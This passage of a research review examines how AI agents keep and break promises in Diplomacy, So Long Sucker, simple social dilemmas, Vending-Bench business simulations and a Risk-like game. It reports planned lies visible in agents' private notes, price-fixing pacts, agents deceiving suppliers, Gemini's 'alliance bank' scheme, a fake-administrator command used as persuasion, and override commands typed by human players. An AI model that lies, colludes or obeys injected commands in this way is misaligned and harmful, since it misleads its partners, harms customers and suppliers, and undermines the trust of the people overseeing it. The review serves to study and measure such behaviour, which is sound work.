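| Past turns and private life | Nothing in the plan | It repeated excuses and stories that people tell |
| Nothing, after a change of plan | No message to check | The ally still relied on the earlier promise |

An AI can also mislead an ally without words. Meta built another program, Diplodocus, for a version of Diplomacy in which players cannot talk. Zijlstra told Dharna and colleagues about a game in which Diplodocus, playing Italy, invaded one of his Austrian home centres. It then repeatedly supported his units when they did not need it. Diplodocus gave up little by doing this, but players of this version read such support as an offer of friendship. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

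### Games against people who knew about the AI

Selected transcripts cannot show how often Cicero broke its word. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to measure this in 24 new games. Two to four people played in each game, and copies of Cicero played the remaining powers. The researchers told the players that AIs were present but not which powers they controlled. By the end of a game, people could identify the AIs fairly reliably.

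Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 places, so a copy would have won about 14 games even if all players had been equally good. Cicero's advantage also varied a lot between powers. Playing Austria, it finished with 7.9 centres on average, compared with 1.0 for people playing Austria. Playing Italy, it finished with 4.1, compared with 3.9 for people.

As in the games Peskov and colleagues studied, people marked their own lies and any messages they suspected were lies. Cicero could not mark its own lies, so the researchers used software to compare the moves promised in messages with the final orders. To measure persuasion, they recorded what each player planned to do before negotiating. A suggestion counted as persuasive if the recipient adopted a move that was not in their original plan.

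| | Cicero to people | People to Cicero | People to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that the sender marked as lies | – | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| Messages that the recipient thought were lies | 14.4% | – | 7.1% |
| Messages with a promise that the sender broke, according to the software | 0.8% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Suggestions that changed the recipient's orders | 10.9% | 8.6% | 21.1% |

The first row adjusts for the fact that people sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied to Cicero more because they believed it did not hold grudges. If they are right, people are more likely to betray an AI that shows no sign of resenting betrayal.

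People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, although the software detected fewer broken promises per message from Cicero than from people. People caught only five of the 45 lies they told each other. Only about half of the broken promises the software reported were real, and it missed 29% of the real ones. It could recognise only promises about particular moves, so it overlooked a false declaration of alliance, and it could not distinguish a lie from a change of plan.

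Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are more deceptive than Cicero, but this depends on whether one counts broken promises per message or per game. Cicero sent about 205 messages per game for each power it played, while people sent about 107. The software found nearly the same number of broken promises per game, about 1.3 for each copy of Cicero and 1.4 for each person. This comparison is rough, because players who lose early have less time to break promises. Still, an ally may care more about how many promises a player breaks in a game than about what share of the player's messages they make up.

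The difference in persuasion is much larger. About one in five suggestions from people changed another person's orders, compared with about one in nine from Cicero. Cicero's arguments may have been poor, but people who had recognised it as an AI may also have considered its suggestions less seriously.

### Whether trust decided Cicero's games

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero won more through tactics than cooperation. They tested this in 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three copies could send messages and four could not. In some games the three could write freely, in some they could send only messages about moves, and in the rest the program replaced their messages with random ones from old games. The best kind of communication added 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, and the true effect could have been zero. Playing France instead of Russia added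 2.8 centres.

Messages between copies of the same program may add little information, however, because the copies already predict each other's moves in the same way. Messages seemed to matter a great deal when Bakhtin and colleagues had put a single Cicero against six programs that imitated human players.

| Version of Cicero | Average score against six imitators |
|---|---|
| Standard | 32.0% |
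| Sends no messages | 13.7% |
| Messages do not depend on its plans, and no filters | 35.5% |
| Sends about four times as many messages | 50.4% |

The imitators responded to how much Cicero wrote, regardless of whether its messages made sense. They had learned that players who exchange many friendly messages tend to cooperate, so they treated the messages as a cause of cooperation. People are probably harder to win over, and Bakhtin and colleagues warn against relying on this test.

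In the league games, Cicero took part in an average of 2.6 successful joint moves per game, in which one player supported a move that another made. If it had played the orders it planned before each conversation, the figure would have been 2.1. Talking therefore improved its cooperation with people, but it still cooperated less than the human players, who averaged 3.5. This gives some reason to doubt Meta's claim, reported in The Decoder's *Meta's Diplomacy AI can negotiate, persuade and cooperate*, that people preferred Cicero as an ally.

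Cicero outscored those players while coordinating less with others, and it kept winning against people who often suspected it of lying. Trust helped Cicero but does not seem to have decided most of its games. Neither team tested a silent Cicero against people in games where the others could talk. That test would have measured the value of its conversations more directly.

Cicero's success is also weak evidence of how much other players lose by breaking promises. A player with much better tactics can do without an ally who has stopped trusting them, but a weaker player who breaks as many promises may need that ally to advance.

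## How language models keep and break agreements with one another

Cicero learned Diplomacy from human games and used a planning program to choose its moves. General-purpose language models have had no such training. A single model reads the board, makes promises and decides whether to keep them, and nothing in its design ties its messages to its orders. Since 2025, researchers have set such models against each other in Diplomacy, So Long Sucker, simpler games and a simulated business.

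### Promises in full games of Diplomacy

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) built software that lets any language model play the full game of Diplomacy. The software describes the board in words, lists the legal orders and gives each agent a private diary. After each round of messages, the agents rate every other power on a five-point scale from enemy to ally.

To compare models, the researchers had each one play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, an open model from Mistral. The games stopped after the 1925 game year. The paper gives the number of models as 13 in one place and 16 in another. Larger models generally did better.

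The study of promises was much smaller, with four models and eight games for each. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out the promises that France made and sorted them into four types. If it found several possible promises, the researchers used only the one it was most confident about. A second copy judged whether France's next orders kept the promise.

| Share of promises broken | Qwen3 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Kimi-K2 | Mistral-Small |
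|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to attack | 34% | 19% | 49% | 29% |
| Not to interfere | 25% | 10% | 30% | 23% |
| To join an attack | 62% | 60% | 62% | 78% |
| To support another unit | 74% | 66% | 72% | 76% |
| All promises | 44% | 35% | 51% | 46% |

The overall figures for Qwen3 and Mistral-Small follow from the mix of promises each made. Kimi-K2 promised joint attacks almost twice as often as Gemini, and all four models broke most of those promises. But if Kimi-K2 had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, it would still have broken about 48% of them. These rates can't be compared with the 5% of messages that human players labelled as lies, because most messages contain no promise.

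Duffy and colleagues think the models may have understood which promises would limit them most, and broken those. Another possible explanation is that some promises were easier to keep than others. An agent can keep a promise not to interfere by leaving its units where they are, which the weaker models often did. A promise of support is much harder to keep, because the order has to name the partner's exact move. The game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid, and the judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise. The figures therefore don't distinguish an agent that promised support but wrote the order incorrectly from one that deliberately betrayed its partner.

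The judging adds more uncertainty. In a check on 50 messages, three GPT-4o judges with different randomness settings agreed 84% of the time, but the usual measure, which corrects for chance, put their agreement only halfway between chance and perfect. Because the judges were copies of one model, they may have made the same mistakes.

### What strength does to relationships

As a power gained supply centres, its relationships with the other powers worsened sharply. This held for every model except Claude Opus 4, and it fits the argument about common enemies, since a growing power gives the others a reason to unite. Models mostly rated each other as neutral at the start of a game and had more allies and more enemies by the end. They broke promises to their immediate neighbours more often than promises to distant powers.

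The two highest-scoring models, OpenAI's o3 and Kimi-K2, had different relations with the other powers. o3 stayed on good terms with them even when it had a large army. Duffy and colleagues suspected that these good relations were limiting o3's performance, because it tended not to take territory from allies. To test this, they ran the games again without messages.

o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 0.65 points when the models could exchange messages, which could easily have been chance, and by 3.1 points when they couldn't, which probably wasn't. A point is worth one supply centre or one more year of survival. The larger lead without messages fits the idea that o3 gave up some gains to keep its agreements, but it would also fit if Kimi-K2 were better at negotiating than at moving its armies. The researchers compared the two models' scores separately in each condition, and didn't report a test of whether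 o3's lead differed between conditions.

### Replaying one moment of a game

Results vary so much between full games that testing a single idea can take a great many games. Duffy and colleagues therefore also used a method they call Critical State Analysis, in which they saved a position and replayed one turn from it 30 to 120 times. This took about an eightieth of the computation.

The researchers tested whether a player could persuade hostile powers to stop treating it as an enemy. They started from a saved Diplomacy position, set in 1920, in which all six other powers regard Turkey as an enemy. They told the agent playing Turkey to use one of six methods of persuasion, and ran each method 20 times with each of three models as Turkey. Mistral-Small played the other powers. An attempt succeeded if another power stopped rating Turkey as an enemy.

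Appeals to reason, fairness and empathy had almost no effect. Lying, which worked 11% of the time, and sincere apologies both did clearly better. The sixth method was to include a fake administrator's command in a message, telling the recipient to obey Turkey. It worked 31% of the time and improved ratings by more than twice as much as the best argument, honest or dishonest.

No human player would fall for that command, so an agent negotiating with other agents faces a kind of deception that studies of people don't cover. But Mistral-Small was the only model tested as a recipient, and its better rating shows only a stated attitude, since the replays ended after the messages, before any player had to decide whether to stop attacking Turkey.

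### Separating a planned lie from a change of mind

The dispute over Cicero was hard to settle because its critics had its messages but not the plans behind them. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, designed an experiment that records both. Each round has three steps:

1. Each agent privately writes down what it intends to do, what it will announce and how it will react to the others.
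2. The agents announce their intentions publicly, one after another.
3. After reading all the announcements, each agent privately chooses what to do.

Each agent then sees what everyone did and earned, and gives every other agent a trust score. It uses these scores to plan the next round.

One of the six games is the Diner's Dilemma, in which five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish costs $8 and is worth $10 to the diner who orders it, while a cheap one costs $2 and is worth $5. Each diner comes out $3 ahead if all five order the cheap dish, but only $2 ahead if all five order the expensive one. Yet a diner always gains by switching to the expensive dish, because it is worth $5 more to them and adds only $1.20 to their share of the bill. An agent that says it will order the cheap dish could be doing any of four things.

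| Private plan | Announcement | Action | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Cheap | Cheap | Honest throughout |
| Expensive | Cheap | Expensive | Planned lie |
| Cheap | Cheap | Expensive | Change of mind |
| Expensive | Cheap | Cheap | Planned to lie, then kept its word |

Only the second and third rows involve a broken announcement. Shi and colleagues measure how often agents break their announcements and what share of those broken announcements already contradicted the agent's private plan.

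### How often announcements were false

Shi and colleagues first tested groups of five copies of the same model, using GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. Each group played each game 20 times, with ten rounds each time, so each entry below covers 1,000 decisions. The first percentage is the share of announcements that agents broke. The percentage in brackets, calculated from the paper's detailed results, is the share of those breaches that were planned.

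| Game | GPT-5.2 | Llama 4 Maverick | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 97% (100%) | 98% (100%) | 27% (98%) |
| El Farol: go to a bar that is fun only if fewer than half go | 49% (32%) | 99% (100%) | 37% (74%) |
| Commons: catch up to 5 fish from a lake that can collapse | 74% (54%) | 10% (28%) | 54% (89%) |
| Volunteer: one agent must forgo $1 or all five lose $5 each | 29% (4%) | 66% (87%) | 62% (44%) |
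| Public goods: give up to 5 tokens to a shared pool | 26% (92%) | 88% (95%) | 20% (92%) |
| Weakest link: the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15% (76%) | 25% (75%) | 0% |

Overall, the agents broke nearly half of their announcements, and they had already privately planned about four in five of those breaches. This supports the paper's first main finding, that most broken announcements are planned. One exception was GPT-5.2 in the volunteer game, which announced what it had planned about 80% of the time. In nearly all of its breaches, it changed its plan after reading the others' announcements.

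How honest each of the three models was depended on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 kept its word every time in the weakest-link game, where everyone does best by matching the others' effort, but broke it 62% of the time in the volunteer game. An honesty score from one game would therefore be of little use in predicting how the same model behaves in another.

A false announcement isn't always a betrayal. In the Diner's Dilemma, the Llama agents kept announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. Each earned $2.99 a round on average, almost the highest average the five could reach as a group. The GPT agents broke their word about as often, but they announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, and they averaged $2.00 each.

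### Honest about being selfish

Some agents became much more honest over the ten rounds. In the public goods game, GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in the first round and 5% in the last, while Claude's rate fell from 100% to 8%. Both seemed to have learned to cooperate.

Each agent starts with 5 tokens and can contribute to a pool, which the experimenters multiply by 1.5 and share equally. A group's average earnings are therefore 5 tokens plus half its average contribution. In the last round, the GPT agents averaged 5.03 tokens, so they were giving almost nothing, and they said so. The Claude agents averaged 6.07, so they were giving about 2 tokens each.

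Something similar happened when one Claude agent joined four GPT agents in the Diner's Dilemma. In the first round, about 90% of them announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one. By the fourth, they all announced the expensive dish and ordered it. Their trust scores rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5, although none of them earned more than before. The agents trusted each other to do as they said, which is useful for planning but doesn't show that they had formed an alliance.

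### Groups that mix different models

The paper's second main finding is that models treat announcements differently and some lose heavily as a result. These are the average earnings per round in the Diner's Dilemma when one agent of a different model joined a group and announced first.

| Lone agent | The other four | Lone agent earned | Each of the others earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT | $0.82 | $2.37 |
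| Llama | Claude | $0.02 | $2.62 |
| GPT | Llama | $4.15 | $2.60 |
| Claude | Llama | $5.99 | $1.95 |
| Claude | GPT | $2.00 | $2.00 |

Everyone pays the same share of the bill, so two diners' earnings can differ only through the $5 difference in enjoyment between the dishes. A gap of $2.60 therefore means that the lone Llama agent ordered the cheap dish about half the time, while the Claude agents nearly always ordered the expensive one. Shi and colleagues' explanation is that Llama responded to announcements as if they were commitments, while GPT and Claude treated them as cheap talk. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

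The Llama agent earned less when it announced last, after hearing everyone else, because it believed the false announcements it heard. Its earnings fell to $0.23 among GPT agents, and it lost $0.10 among Claude agents.

The results don't fully fit this explanation. When two Llama agents joined three GPT agents, the Llama agents earned more, at $4.38 a round compared with $1.53 for the GPT agents. Shi and colleagues also describe the gaps in El Farol as small, below $0.40, but their results include a gap of $8.51 in favour of a Claude agent among four Llama agents. Given these irregularities, their advice to test the actual combination of models before relying on it is more persuasive than any general rule about which model exploits which.

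### What private reasoning shows about intention

Calling a lie planned assumes that the agent's private plan shows what it intended. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the plan is also text the model generates and may not reflect the process that produces its choice, so they call their measure self-reported premeditation.

The wording of the prompts may also have raised the figure. The first prompt asks what the agent will do and, separately, what it will say, which suggests that the two could differ. The agent then sees its plan again before it makes its announcement and before it acts. If the plan is to order the expensive dish, the agent may do so partly because it has just reread the plan. Hiding the plan before the last step would show how large this effect is.

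Even so, the agents' private plans came before their actions and usually predicted them, so anyone who read an agent's plan would often have known that its announcement was false. The people who run such agents therefore have a practical reason to monitor this private writing, whether or not it amounts to an intention in the human sense.

Testing whether the plan causes the action would take a different experiment. A researcher could change "expensive" to "cheap" in the plan and see whether the agent's order changes too. If the agent still ordered the expensive dish, the plan would be closer to a description of a decision made some other way.

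It is even harder to tell what an agent intended when it wrote no private plan, as the games of So Long Sucker show.

### So Long Sucker and the "alliance bank"

In January 2026, an independent developer had four models play 162 games of So Long Sucker against each other. The only account is the developer's write-up, which has not been peer-reviewed. The models' results depended heavily on the length of the game.

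| Share of games won | Three chips each, about 17 turns | Seven chips each, about 54 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9% | 90% |
| Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B together | 24% | 0% |

Testing the models only on short games would have identified the wrong one as the most dangerous partner. The developer concludes that short tests underestimate how well a model can deceive. The results are consistent with that, but long games also reward keeping track of the chips, so Gemini may have won partly because its opponents got confused. One person who tried the game against Kimi K2 reported that it lost track of who held what and claimed that players were out when they weren't.

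Gemini's most distinctive trick was what it called an "alliance bank". It offered to hold its partners' chips and promised to return them once the board was clear, but it later announced that the bank had closed and kept the chips.

The scheme suits the rules of So Long Sucker. A player with no chip to play is eliminated unless another player donates one, so a partner who had deposited its chips relied on the player with the most to gain from refusing to return them to keep it in the game. A more careful partner could have deposited one chip and asked for it back before depositing more.

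When four copies of Gemini played each other, they never mentioned the bank in 16 games and instead proposed taking turns in a fixed rotation. The developer takes this to mean that Gemini cooperates with equals and exploits the weak. A simpler explanation may be that a scheme that needs a gullible partner is unlikely to succeed when all the players are equally wary. The turn-taking also can't have lasted to the end of those games, since each still had only one winner.

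The models could write private notes, and the developer found 107 cases in which a note contradicted what the same model was telling the others. In one case, a model wrote that it planned to ally with Blue against Yellow and then betray Blue, while publicly inviting Yellow to work with it. A contradictory note is better evidence of a deliberate lie than the public message alone.

GPT-OSS never used the notes in 146 games. The developer suggests that it was therefore "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talking with no concern for what is true, rather than lying. The unused notes are weak evidence for this, because a model can work out a plan without writing it in the notes.

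### Price pacts between rival shops

The rules of Diplomacy and So Long Sucker allow lying. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, runs a simulation closer to ordinary business, called Vending-Bench Arena. Each agent manages a vending machine next to its rivals' machines for a simulated year and tries to make the most money.

In July 2026, Andon Labs reported on runs with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The agents emailed each other under human names. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, they knew they were writing to other AIs but not which ones. They could complain to simulated management, which sent an automatic reply and never intervened, so nothing enforced their agreements.

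Sol proposed that nobody should sell drinks, which cost them all $1.50 a bottle, for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus matched the new price the next day. Sol then asked management to fine or disqualify Opus for breaking the agreement, although Sol had broken it first.

An example shows why such a pact is fragile. Suppose customers buy 300 bottles a day from whichever machine is cheapest, and three machines with the same price split the sales equally.

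| | The agent that cuts its price earns per day |
|---|---|
| All three keep to $2.15 | $65 |
| It cuts to $2.14 and the others don't | $192 |
| The others then match $2.14 | $64 |
| The others cut to $1.50 instead | $0 |

The betrayer gains $127 on the first day. If its rivals only match its price, it then loses $1 a day, so the betrayal stays profitable for 127 days. If they sell at cost, the gain is gone in two days. Opus only matched the price. Sizov (2026), in a Ukrainian report on the test, adds that Opus accused Sol of manipulation but declined to report it because it considered undercutting to be competition, not fraud.

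Opus was a victim, but it also broke agreements itself. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it broke 11 truces with its rivals across all runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. Inc. Russia adds that Opus proposed or joined price pacts in all six runs and sometimes planned to undercut its partners while negotiating with them.

These counts don't show which models are more reliable. A model that makes more pacts has more to break, so a fair comparison would need the number of pacts each model made. It would also need a rule for cases like Opus's matching price cut, which broke the pact only after Sol had broken it. According to Inc. Russia, Andon Labs itself cautioned that there were too few runs to compare the models confidently.

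Opus broke the most pacts but didn't win. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, gives final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus and $3,200 for Kimi. The leaderboard of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lists $11,182 as Opus's score in a separate test with no rivals, though some reports give that figure as its winning total in the competition.

In this case, keeping the agreements would also have done harm. They were price-fixing pacts, which are illegal between real competitors in many countries, and an agent that kept every one would have been a better partner to its rivals but would have overcharged its customers all year. TechRepublic reports that Opus recognised at one point that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against it, but later proposed similar arrangements.

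### How conduct changes between versions

Models change so quickly that findings about one may not hold for its successor. Andon Labs has tested a series of Anthropic's models in Vending-Bench during 2026.

| Model | Price pacts with rivals | Deceived suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Recruited all three rivals | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | Fewer than earlier models | None found |
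| Claude Fable 5 (June) | The only one of three models to propose any | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Proposed or joined them in all six runs | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | None | Yes |

The details for Opus 4.6 come from the fan site Claude World. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Opus 4.8 as better behaved but worse at making money. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that the old tactics had returned. In one run, Fable 5 wrote privately about profiting from a rival while making the rival dependent on it for supplies. The table shows no steady trend in honesty.

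The latest results, in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), cover four competitive games, of which GPT-6 Sol won three. None of the three models colluded on prices, so they had no price pacts to break. But all three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed to, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of not mentioning duplicate shipments.

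These models would have shown a great improvement on a test that counted only broken pacts between rivals. They were instead dishonest with parties that had no machine next door and could not retaliate by cutting prices.

### Instructions that reward winning

The agents in these studies may break agreements because they were told to win. Shi and colleagues told their agents to "maximize your outcome". Claude World quotes a Vending-Bench prompt from February with an instruction to do whatever it takes. A person given that instruction before a game might also reasonably conclude that lying was allowed.

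Instructions can substantially change how a model plays. Duffy and colleagues wrote three increasingly aggressive versions of their Diplomacy prompts, and in the last they told the agent that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards". The share of units that Mistral-Small ordered to hold fell from 59% to 24%. Devstral-Small, playing France, won nine games out of ten, up from three. Prompt wording can affect how a model moves its armies, so it may also affect how often the model keeps its promises.

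Instructions probably don't fully explain why models break agreements. Duffy and colleagues deliberately used plain prompts with little guidance in their benchmark games. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, every agent received the same general instruction, yet agents broke between 0% and 99% of their announcements, depending on the model and the game. The instruction may make lying acceptable, but something else determines when a model lies.

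Instructions can also make models behave better. TechRepublic describes a separate test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which explicitly telling models not to coerce others reduced the worst behaviour in all the models tested. For announcements, Shi and colleagues suggest trying to tell every agent what an announcement commits it to, or penalising agents that don't do what they announced.

The agents in Vending-Bench also knew that the business was simulated. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson doesn't think that excuses them. According to Inc. Russia, he told reporters that people can generally tell a game from real life, but that nobody has shown that today's models can. If he is right, it is unsafe to assume that a model that breaks agreements in a simulation would keep them with a real supplier. Running the same business twice, once with an instruction only to make money and once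 with an added instruction to honour agreements, would at least show how much of the behaviour a user could prevent by asking.

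## AI agents that negotiate with people

Most games in which language models broke agreements with one another had no human players. People may be harder to fool than models are, but they may also feel freer to break a promise to a machine. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues compared people and models by having them play a conquest game from the same starting positions.

### A conquest game with secret goals

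In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed a simplified relative of the board game Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories. Ten form four corner regions, and the other two are "chokepoints" that control diagonal movement across the board. Each player has a secret goal of capturing two diagonally opposite regions, and the first to succeed wins alone.

Each player wants one of two pairs of regions on the board, so any two players want either the same regions or entirely different ones. Players see only the territories they hold or border, so they can't tell from the board whether a partner wants the same regions, and the partner may lie about it.

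On each turn, a player adds troops, may attack, and may open one private conversation of up to eight messages. The player can also place up to two support troops on an opponent's territory. These troops are useless at home, so the only drawback to giving them away is that they strengthen a rival. The game does not enforce agreements between players.

In one game, the agent playing Yellow hid its conflicting goal from Blue, allied with both Blue and Green, and then persuaded Blue to attack Green. When Blue later betrayed Yellow, Yellow pretended to forgive the attack and rebuilt the alliance to get Blue's support troops. Yellow then won by attacking Blue on turn 17.

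Forty students and faculty members at Berkeley played 82 games, each against three agents drawn from a pool of six models. The researchers then replayed the games from the same starting positions with an agent in the person's place, once using agents drawn from the whole pool and once using Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models in the pool.

| | People | Agents from all six models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
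|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 73.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of support given, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises of support received, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Negotiations in which the player deceived the other | – | 20.2% | 31.2% |

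Four equally good players would each win 25% of games, so people did well, about as well as Gemini. The main text of the paper's results gives 83.5% as the rate at which people closed deals, but the introduction and the detailed results in the appendix both give 73.5%, so the higher figure is probably a misprint. People closed fewer deals than the models by either figure.

The paper's summary also calls people significantly less reliable than the models, but this is true only of the comparison with Gemini. The gap between 65.4% and 70.2% could easily be due to chance. People also hardly ever promised support, so the percentages cover different mixes of promises, some of which are easier to keep than others.

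Gemini deceived its partners more often than the average agent but also kept more of its agreements. An agent can do both by keeping each specific promise while hiding its goal from its partner, as Yellow did with Blue. Counting broken promises would not reveal this kind of dishonesty. O'Neill and colleagues detected it by having GPT-5.2 read the private reasons that agents wrote alongside their messages. People wrote no such reasons, so nobody knows how often they deceived the agents.

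People and agents differed most clearly in bargaining. People received more than five promises of support for each one they gave, while the average agent gave more than it received. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) summarises another experiment in which people also bargained harder. They made less generous offers than language models and were refused more often, though groups of people and groups of models gained about the same in total. Hard bargaining was less risky in the conquest game because the agents agreed to nearly everything.

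### What new instructions changed

O'Neill and colleagues then changed the agents' instructions and had them play other models from 162 starting positions. In one version, they barred the agent from negotiating.

| Change | Games won | Agreements kept | Negotiations with deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 70.6% | 21.1% |
| No negotiation | 12.3% | – | – |
| Keep the same partner throughout | 16.7% | 77.0% | 7.4% |
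| Bargain harder | 30.9% | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Ask for more support | 30.9% | 69.6% | 22.9% |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 62.2% | 83.0% |

An agent that couldn't negotiate won slightly more than half as often as one that could. Agents that kept a single partner also won less often, but that difference could have been due to chance.

Instructing agents to deceive raised their wins from 36 games to 53. Agents told to ask for more support won 50, although they deceived their partners hardly more than before. A difference of three games in 162 is too small to show that an agent needs to lie to do better. Much of the gain may come from asking for more when the other side nearly always agrees.

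The evidence for each change is also weaker than it looks. With five comparisons, it is more likely that at least one will appear significant by chance. Under a common correction for this, none of the changes in win rate would count as significant. All of these opponents were models, so the experiment doesn't show how well the deceptive agents would do against people.

### People against models in So Long Sucker

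Results were far more lopsided in So Long Sucker. In January 2026, the developer who ran the games between language models put the game online and let visitors play against three agents. According to *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, the developer's own report, people won 535 of the 605 games they finished (88.4%) and were the first player out in only 3.5% of games.

Visitors finished a game in only about one in ten of the sessions they started. The developer argues that this doesn't distort the result, because only 20 of the 2,900 people who quit after playing at least one turn had already lost all their chips. But players can see that they are losing well before they run out of chips. A more cautious estimate counts all 1,117 games in which the person reached turn 20, of which 605 were finished. If every unfinished game is counted as a loss, people still won about 48%, nearly twice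 the 25% expected by chance.

People probably beat these agents easily, but the exact figure is not very reliable. The report is self-published, and its totals don't add up. It counts 605 games with people and 146 without, but gives the total as 698. It also treats 605 games as 605 people, although some visitors may have played more than once. It reports that Gemini 3 Flash won 70% of long games between models, but the developer earlier reported 90%.

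The developer concludes that AI deception works on other AIs but not on people, though the games hardly tested this. The "alliance bank", in which Gemini offered to hold its partners' chips, came up only seven times in 607 games. The report also counts 1,245 "gaslighting" phrases, but 1,000 of them are "as promised", which a player might use after keeping a promise.

A simpler explanation is that the agents mostly fought each other. When an agent captured a pile, it hit another agent 86% of the time and the person 14% of the time, compared with 33% for the person if it had chosen evenly among its three opponents. The person could wait while the agents weakened one another. The models were also small or openly available rather than the strongest of their day, and an earlier player had noticed one losing track of who held which chips.

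In 12 games, people typed commands such as an order to forget all previous instructions, but none of the agents obeyed. In the Diplomacy replays described earlier, a fake administrator's command was the most effective form of persuasion, so the success of such attacks seems to depend on the model and the command.

### Whether people exploit cooperative machines

An agent that keeps its promises may still do badly if people are less willing to keep theirs. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) asked whether people cooperate less with machines out of distrust or because they feel free to exploit them.

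Their trust game makes it possible to tell these apart. The first player can end the game, leaving each player with 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player can then honour that trust, which gives each player 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. The researchers told participants whether their partner was a person or an AI, and the AI's choices imitated those of people in the same game.

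The table gives the share of participants who cooperated in this game and three others. Chicken is like a prisoner's dilemma, except that both players do worst when neither cooperates.

| Game | With a person | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% |

Players who moved first trusted an AI as readily as a person. Players who moved second already knew that their partner had trusted them, and most of them took the AI's points. In every game, participants expected about as much cooperation from an AI as from a person, so distrust can't explain the difference in how they treated the two.

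The stag hunt results rule out a desire to beat the machine as the main explanation. In this game, cooperating gives both players 100 points, while a player who abandons a cooperative partner gets 50 and leaves the partner with nothing. Someone who mainly wanted to beat the machine would take the 50. Few people did, and the rate did not differ significantly between human and AI partners. People exploited machines when they could profit from it, and they reported feeling guilty about exploiting a person but not an AI.

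People's willingness to exploit machines varies by country. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan. Participants cooperated equally with machines and people, and felt much the same about exploiting either. The researchers had predicted that they would exploit machines too, though perhaps less than Americans.

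Exploiting an agent can also hurt the person it acts for. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) ran a large online experiment in which ChatGPT took over the decisions of one of two human players. The other player became less fair, trusting, trustworthy and cooperative. This finding is more relevant to people who negotiate through an agent than findings about how people treat a machine with no stake in the outcome.

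Those experiments mostly concern single decisions, and partners couldn't talk in the 2021 study's games. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), 1,152 people exchanged messages with a partner before each round of a prisoner's dilemma. They had a new partner every round and knew whether it was an AI. Some agents had instructions to be cooperative, some selfish, and some fair, which meant balancing their own interest against the common interest while slightly favouring their own.

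The cooperative agents always kept their promises, yet people cooperated with them significantly less than with other people. Only the fair agents, which sometimes broke their promises, got as much cooperation as people did. People cooperated most with agents that broke a small share of their promises.

This doesn't show that an agent should sometimes lie, because the fair agents also wrote different messages, reached more agreements and gave participants a stronger impression that others were cooperating. Partners also changed every round, so an agent could only avoid being an easy target after an agreement by breaking its promise. In a longer relationship, it could keep its word and stop helping a partner who had cheated it.

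Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, studied 234 people, most of whom played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against GPT-5.2, knowing that it was an AI. Each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Without chatting, people cooperated in 49% of rounds. A single chat before the game raised this to 84%, and a chat before every round raised it to 85%. People who chatted with another person before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less often than those who chatted with the AI, though this difference was only marginally significant and had largely faded by the last games.

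When cooperation between a person and GPT-5.2 broke down, the person usually defected first (82% of breakdowns with a single chat and 95% with repeated chats). GPT-5.2 generally played tit-for-tat, so it was not easy to exploit. Without chat, it kept punishing a defection for 2.4 rounds on average.

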